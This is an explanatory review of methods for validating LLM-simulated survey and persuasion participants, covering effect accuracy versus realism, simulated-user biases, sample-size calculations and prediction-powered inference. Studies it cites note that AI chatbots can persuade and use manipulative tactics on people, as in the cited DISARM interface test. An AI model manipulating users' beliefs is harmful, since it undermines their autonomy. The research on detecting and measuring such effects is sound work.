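Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, tested whether realistic simulated answers also yield accurate estimates of treatment effects. They used an existing experiment on climate change with 59,508 people in 62 countries. Each person received either no intervention or one of 11, such as a statement of the scientific consensus or a letter-writing exercise. The experiment measured belief in climate change, support for climate policies, and action, using a task in which participants could get up to eight trees planted. Li and Ji rescaled all three measures to run from 0 to 100.

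Three small language models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku) then simulated every participant. Li and Ji scored each simulation on two measures. *Statistical realism* is how closely the simulated answers match the real ones, measured mainly by the average error per individual. *Treatment-effect accuracy* is how closely the simulated difference between an intervention group and the control group matches the real difference. They also compared the language models with two conventional regression models fitted to human answers.

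| | Average miss for an individual's answer | Average miss for an intervention's effect |
|---|---|---|
| Language models | 24.3 to 26.1 points | 8.7 to 9.4 points |
| Regression models | 23.0 to 23.7 points | 4.3 to 4.4 points |

The language models were almost as good as the regressions at predicting answers, but their errors about effects were twice as large.

Li and Ji selected prompts using only the control group, as a developer without experimental data would have to. The prompt that produced the most realistic answers included the answers of six similar real participants. When they used this prompt for the full experiment, the error in the predicted effects increased in eight of the nine combinations of model and outcome. For Claude's predictions about action, the error rose from 8.4 to 44.2 points.

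Another prompt told the model to work out the person's values and beliefs before answering. It reduced the error about effects in eight of the nine combinations, but it didn't consistently make individual answers more realistic. With GPT-4o-mini, it further exaggerated the correlation between belief in climate change and action, which was 0.11 among real people, 0.39 among people simulated with the basic prompt, and 0.75 among those simulated with this one.

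The two kinds of error correlated at only 0.10 across countries. That figure is weaker evidence than the others because the human effects are uncertain. Dividing 59,508 people among 62 countries and 12 groups leaves about 80 people per group in each country. If answers within a country have a standard deviation of 25 points, even a perfect simulator would miss the measured effect by about 3 points on average, and this noise would hide part of any real relationship. But the noise can't explain why one prompt made the errors so much larger, since the human data stayed the same. Two more climate experiments, in 12 and 27 countries, also showed no consistent link between realism and accuracy. Li and Ji tested only climate change, and larger models might do better.

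A simulator's error cancels out of the estimated effect if it is the same in both conditions, but even a small error biases the estimate if it differs between them. A simulator whose ratings are 2 points too low without the message and 3 points too high with it looks realistic, but it turns a real effect of 5 points into 10.

Mostly accurate labels can still produce wrong estimates. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) cites a demonstration in which a model's labels were 90% accurate, but a regression using them gave an estimate that was off by about 30%. The 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

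### Real users and their simulated twins

*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that simulated users were unrealistic in many ways but often responded to differences between chatbots as people did. In the experiment, 530 people from 52 countries talked to four chatbots: a standard Llama model, one with information about the user in its prompt, and two with extra training on people's preferences. Participants didn't know which was which. They talked to all four about a subject of their choice and ranked them, then did the same for three more themes, such as emotional wellbeing.

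GPT-4o then played each participant. Its prompt contained the person's demographic details, their description of their values, and what they wanted from an AI. In one version, it ranked the chatbots based on the real participant's transcripts. In the other, it talked to the chatbots itself on the same themes and then ranked them.

The second version therefore matched the people, the chatbots and the instructions, but not the conversations. The simulated users often chose familiar policy debates such as universal basic income, while only real users brought up some sensitive subjects and recent events. The simulated users also wrote differently from the real ones. A language model scored the messages from 1 to 10 for sycophancy, *relationship-seeking* (treating the other party as a friend) and several other traits.

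| | Real users | Simulated users |
|---|---|---|
| Average sycophancy of the user | 1.18 | 3.41 |
| Average naturalness of the user's writing | 7.28 | 2.27 |
| Change in the user's sycophancy after the chatbot's rises by 1 | +0.057 | +0.057 |
| Change in the chatbot's sycophancy after the user's rises by 1 | +0.151 | −0.084 |
| Change in the user's relationship-seeking after the chatbot's rises by 1 | +0.074 | −0.016 (not significant) |

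The simulated users flattered the chatbots far more than real users did, but when a chatbot became more flattering, both groups' flattery increased by the same amount. The simulated users therefore had effect fidelity on flattery, but not level fidelity. They had neither effect fidelity nor level fidelity on relationship-seeking.

The simulated users' preferences also depended on many of the same features as real users' did. An extra 100 characters raised the odds of ranking a chatbot first by about 15%, with no significant difference between real and simulated users. The same was true of flattery, specific advice and clear opinions. But only the real users preferred chatbots that sought a relationship.

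Averaged over everyone, the simulated users' preferences for the four chatbots had a correlation of 0.98 or 0.99 with real people's. A high correlation means less with only four chatbots, and the version that read real transcripts reversed the top two. GPT-4o was much less accurate at predicting individuals' preferences. It picked the participant's favourite 40% of the time when it read the real transcripts and 32% of the time when it held its own conversations, compared with 25% for random guessing. Participants' own scores and rankings agreed on the favourite 69% of the time.

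The order of the chatbots also had far more influence on the simulated users than on people. After their own conversations, the simulated users ranked the first chatbot in the list best in 44.9% of cases and the last one in 7.2%. For people, the figures were 24.1% and 28.6%. Kirk and colleagues had randomised the order, so this bias didn't favour any one chatbot, but it could have decided the ranking in a test with a fixed order.

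These results are compatible with Li and Ji's because accuracy about people's answers and accuracy about effects don't guarantee each other. Li and Ji's simulators nearly matched a good predictor of individual answers but did much worse on effects, while some of Kirk and colleagues' simulated users had the wrong level but the right slope. The tasks also differed. In PRISM-X, the simulator reacted to features of a text it was shown, such as length or flattery. In the climate experiment, it had to predict how an intervention would change a person, including the person's actions, where its errors were largest. However, PRISM-X measured which chatbot people preferred, not whether their beliefs changed, so it can't show that a simulated target responds to persuasion as a real person would.

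### A human experiment to reproduce

To check a simulated target, researchers need a human experiment in which some changes to the persuader have a large effect and others have little. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) is a good candidate. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they found convincing. A language model summarised it as a statement, and the participant rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. The analysis included only people whose first rating was at least 50.

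In the second of two experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 argued against the theory in a dialogue or in a single message tailored to the participant. A control group talked to GPT-5.2 about another topic, such as cats and dogs.

| Condition | People | Average fall in belief | Share who began above 50 and ended below it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | 336 | 14.6 | 23.1% |
| Single message | 364 | 11.8 | 16.8% |
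| Unrelated conversation | 203 | 1.4 | 1.5% |

Adjusted for starting belief, the dialogue lowered belief by 13.1 points more than the unrelated conversation did, and the single message lowered it by 10.3 points more than the unrelated conversation. A simulator should reproduce both differences, but a simulated target that gives in to any persuader could also reproduce them.

The comparison between the dialogue and the single message is of limited use for checking a simulator because the human result is imprecise. The dialogue did better by 2.8 points, with a 95% interval from just below zero to 5.7, so a simulator that shows no difference and one that shows a difference of 5 points are both consistent with the human data.

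The first experiment provides a harder test. GPT-4 lowered belief by 10.9 points when it used evidence and reasons, but by only 3.8 points when Costello and colleagues instructed it to persuade without either. That instruction made it close to a naive persuader, although it still told stories and appealed to empathy. A simulated target that responds to pressure more than to reasons would probably change its mind more in this condition than the real participants did.

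Other changes made no clear difference to people. Belief fell by 11.6 points when the model was told to inform instead of persuade, by 13.8 when its replies were about half as long, and by 9.1 when participants knew the model would try to change their minds. Each comparison could have missed a difference of up to 6 or 7 points. These comparisons are still worth including because simulators tend to show effects that people do not. Hullman and colleagues report that in a large set of replications, language models produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that were not significant in people.

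A fair comparison would give each simulated target the real participant's theory and first rating, because models are poor at guessing opening opinions. It should also account for dropouts. In the second experiment, 5.1% of participants in the dialogue condition left before the final rating, compared with 0.8% of those who got a single message. This hardly affected the result, since the dialogue still did 12.5 points better than the control when Costello and colleagues counted everyone who left as unmoved. But more people might leave a longer or more annoying conversation, and a simulated target that always stays could then make the persuader look much more effective than it is.

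### The checks in order

The procedure below starts with effect fidelity and then looks for ways in which a simulator could match people for the wrong reason.

1. Vary what the persuader or assistant does, assign real and simulated people to the same versions at random, and compare how much each group's response changes. This detects a simulator that reacts too strongly or too weakly, such as GPT-6 Luna, whose pushback didn't depend on whether the assistant agreed. A match doesn't prove that the simulator will react correctly to other changes. Two errors may also have cancelled out, for example if drift made up for a weak response to the argument.

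2. Add a naive persuader and a conversation about an unrelated topic. These detect movement that needs no argument. Moore and colleagues, who tested simulated targets as well as people, found that an ordinary language model in this role can respond too strongly to naive persuasion. Real people must go through the same conditions, because they may move a little too. A simulator that passes can distinguish an argument from no argument, but perhaps not a good argument from a bad one.

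3. Have the persuader argue both sides of each claim. This detects a pull towards the model's own opinion, and Moore and colleagues found that an ordinary language model playing the target can move much more easily in one direction. People's responses may also be lopsided because one side has better arguments, so the simulator should match the human difference. Symmetry alone proves little, since a target that gives in equally to both sides is symmetrical.

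4. Ask negative-control questions in every condition, as Lin and colleagues did. These detect drift between conditions. Matching answers don't rule it out, because the groups may still differ in traits that the questions don't reflect.

5. Rank several AI systems by their effect on people, then by their effect on simulated people. This detects errors that would lead a developer to choose the wrong system. Moore and colleagues got different rankings of persuaders from two kinds of simulated target, an ordinary language model and one designed to keep explicit track of its beliefs. A correct ranking doesn't show that the effects are the right size, and with four systems, a random order is correct one time in 24.

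6. Repeat the comparison with topics, persuaders and people that played no part in choosing the model or prompt. This detects a simulator that fits only the data used to tune it. Success on new topics of the same kind doesn't prove that the simulator works on a different kind.

7. Run the checks again after every model update. This detects changes in a simulator that still has the same name and prompt. Passing again doesn't show that the human results are still current.

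Researchers can begin the second, third and fourth checks without recruiting anyone, and reject a simulator that fails badly. Li and Ji did something similar when they rewrote three of the climate interventions to remove or reverse their persuasive force. GPT-4o-mini's predictions for belief and policy support generally moved in the expected direction, but its predictions for action showed no consistent pattern. A simulator should at least respond sensibly to such edits, but doing so doesn't show that the size of its response is right.

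For the sixth check, Hullman and colleagues describe a method that doesn't require knowing what the model has memorised. Researchers first list every scenario they care about, for example all combinations of 20 claims, five persuaders and two conversation lengths. They draw a random sample from this list and collect human answers for each scenario in it. They use one part of the sample to choose the prompt and the other to measure accuracy. The measured accuracy applies to the whole list, even if the model saw some of the scenarios in training, but not to claims outside the list.

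To generalise further, researchers need experiments that can't have been in the model's training data. A simulator that reproduces the results of *Just the Facts* next year may have been trained on the paper. According to Hullman and colleagues, a review of 53 studies comparing language models with human participants found only one that tested predictions on new scenarios.

Repeating the checks is easy if only the simulator has changed and the messages are fixed, because the same human answers still apply. If the persuader has changed, researchers need new human data, since nobody knows how people would respond to the new version. People also change. Among PRISM-X participants, the share who used language models daily rose from 5.3% in 2023 to 32.3% in 2025, and regular users may respond to a chatbot's arguments differently from people who have never used one.

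### How many people does a check need?

The number of people depends mainly on how much belief shifts vary between individuals. In Shen and colleagues' experiment on everyday advice, the standard deviation σ was about 22 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of δ points between two groups at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²

For a difference of 5 points, this gives 2 × 7.84 × 484 / 25, or about 304 people per group.

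| Difference to detect | People per group |
|---|---|
| 10 points | 76 |
| 5 points | 304 |
| 3 points | about 840 |
| 2 points | about 1,900 |

The assumed standard deviation of 22 points seems reasonable. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) tested an interface that points out a chatbot's manipulative tactics during the conversation. People without these warnings moved 15.3 points towards the chatbot's aim (standard deviation 25.0), and people with them moved 3.3 points (standard deviation 22.6). With a standard deviation of 25 points, detecting a 5-point difference would take about 390 people per group instead of 304.

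Detecting an effect is easier than measuring it precisely enough to check a simulator. With 300 people per group, the 95% margin of error for the human effect is

1.96 × 22 × √(2 / 300) ≈ 3.5 points

If real people show an effect of 5 points, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 8.5. A simulator that predicts 2 points and one that predicts 8 would both fit the data, although the second predicts four times as much persuasion. Adding more simulated people can't narrow this range because the uncertainty is in the human result. Reducing the margin of error from 3.5 points to 2 takes about 930 real people per group, and reaching 1 point takes about 3,700.

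The ranking check needs many participants when chatbots are similarly persuasive. If the true difference between two chatbots is 2 points, a developer needs about 1,900 people per chatbot to have a good chance of detecting it. A smaller study can show whether a simulator distinguishes a very persuasive chatbot from a weak one, but it can't establish whether the simulator ranks similar chatbots correctly.

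The number of topics matters too, because a chatbot's effect differs from one topic to another. Suppose the effect has a standard deviation of 4 points across topics. If the check covers four topics, the average effect has a standard error of at least 4 / √4, or 2 points, as an estimate for topics in general, no matter how many people take part. With 16 topics, the minimum is 1 point. So for a fixed number of participants, it is usually better to spread them over many topics than to measure the effect on a few topics very precisely.

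### Correcting simulated answers with a small human sample

Even an inaccurate simulator can be useful if researchers measure its errors on real people and correct for them. One method is *prediction-powered inference*. It needs real belief shifts from some people, simulated shifts for those same people, and simulated shifts for a much larger group from the same population. Hullman and colleagues give the formula for an average, which in simpler symbols is

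corrected average = H − λ × (S₁ − S₂)

H is the average real shift, S₁ is the average simulated shift for the same people, and S₂ is the average simulated shift for the larger group. The weight λ (lambda) sets how much the simulator affects the result.

Suppose that 300 real people move by an average of 4.0 points. The simulator predicts 9.0 points for these people and 8.4 points for 10,000 others. The difference of 0.6 suggests that the 300 happen to be slightly easier to persuade than the wider population. With a weight of 0.46, the corrected average is

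4.0 − 0.46 × (9.0 − 8.4) ≈ 3.7

The simulator's predictions are about 5 points too high, but this error raises S₁ and S₂ equally, so it cancels out. Using the average of the 10,000 simulated shifts directly as the estimate would have given an answer more than twice as large.

The method reduces random error only as far as the simulator can predict who moves more than others. Let ρ be the correlation between real and simulated shifts, σ the standard deviation of the real shifts and s that of the simulated ones. With n real people and an unlimited number of simulated ones, the variance of the corrected average is

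(σ² + λ²s² − 2λρσs) / n

This is smallest when λ = ρσ / s, where it equals

σ² × (1 − ρ²) / n

The variance therefore falls by a fraction ρ². The best correlation Shen and colleagues found between predicted and real shifts was 0.46, and 0.46² is about 0.21. At best, the simulator replaces about a fifth of the participants, so an experiment that would otherwise need 304 people per group would need only about 240. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives the same rule of thumb, that the required human sample falls by roughly ρ².

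The weight, λ, also matters. If real and simulated shifts have the same standard deviation and λ is 1 instead of 0.46, the variance is 8% higher than without the simulator. A useless simulator does little harm at the best weight, which is near zero.

The benefit of adding simulated answers soon levels off. If there are N simulated people in the larger group, the saving is ρ² × N / (n + N). In this example, the saving is about 11% with as many simulated people as real ones and 19% with ten times as many. It can't exceed 21% unless the predictions improve. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) finds similarly diminishing returns when LLM ratings supplement human reviews.

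Even a one-fifth reduction in participants is probably too optimistic for simulated targets. Shen and colleagues' models read a real conversation, but for people who never took part, a simulator has to invent the conversation too. Part of the correlation of 0.46 may also come from the participant's first rating. Researchers can adjust for that rating without a language model, so the model reduces the number of participants further only if it adds information beyond that rating.

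In practice, the gains in precision have been small. Hullman and colleagues describe a study in which adding 100,000 predicted decisions to 10,000 human decisions about moral dilemmas gave the precision of at most 11,275 human decisions, a gain of about 13%. Another study found gains of up to 14% on two social surveys. In *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (2026), using the best language models to estimate survey averages was equivalent to adding only 2.6% to 2.8% more respondents. On one of the two surveys, using a predictor trained on earlier human data was equivalent to adding 12.2%. By comparison, *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) advises aiming for a ρ² of at least 0.4, or a correlation of about 0.63.

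In a randomised experiment, researchers have a simpler option that needs no additional simulated people. They can predict each participant's shift from information collected before the conversation and include the prediction in the analysis, as they might include age or the first rating. Because participants are randomly assigned to chatbots, the predictions should be similar across groups. *AI-Assisted Variance Reduction in Randomized Experiments* (2026) explains that poor predictions therefore don't bias the estimated effect, at least in large samples, although they may not make it more precise.

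Prediction-powered inference assumes that the human sample represents the population of interest, but online volunteers often don't. *Doubly robust* estimation can adjust for the difference. It starts with the average simulated shift in the population and adds the simulator's average error on real participants, giving more weight to people who are underrepresented in the sample. For example, if half of the participants are under 30 but only a fifth of the population is, each younger participant gets a weight of 0.4 and each older one a weight of 1.6.

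The result is correct in large samples if either the weights or the predictions are correct. If the weights are correct, the errors measured on the participants can be used to estimate the simulator's error for the population. If the predictions are correct, the errors average out to zero whatever the weights. If both are wrong, some bias can remain. Hullman and colleagues discuss this approach, and *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) applies it to ratings from imperfect personas.

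Human answers are also more useful for some questions than for others. If a simulator predicts belief shifts well for diet but badly for religion, more of the real participants should discuss religion. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) uses earlier pairs of human and simulated answers to estimate how much uncertainty will remain for each new question, so researchers can divide the human sample among questions without a pilot study.

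All of these corrections need data from real people in the experiment being analysed. Human data on last year's chatbot can't correct simulated responses to this year's unless the simulator makes the same errors with both, and researchers can only check this by testing the new chatbot on people. Hullman and colleagues also ask whether a researcher who has recruited enough people to estimate the simulator's bias reliably would be just as happy to use the human answers alone. With a saving of a fifth or less, many probably would.
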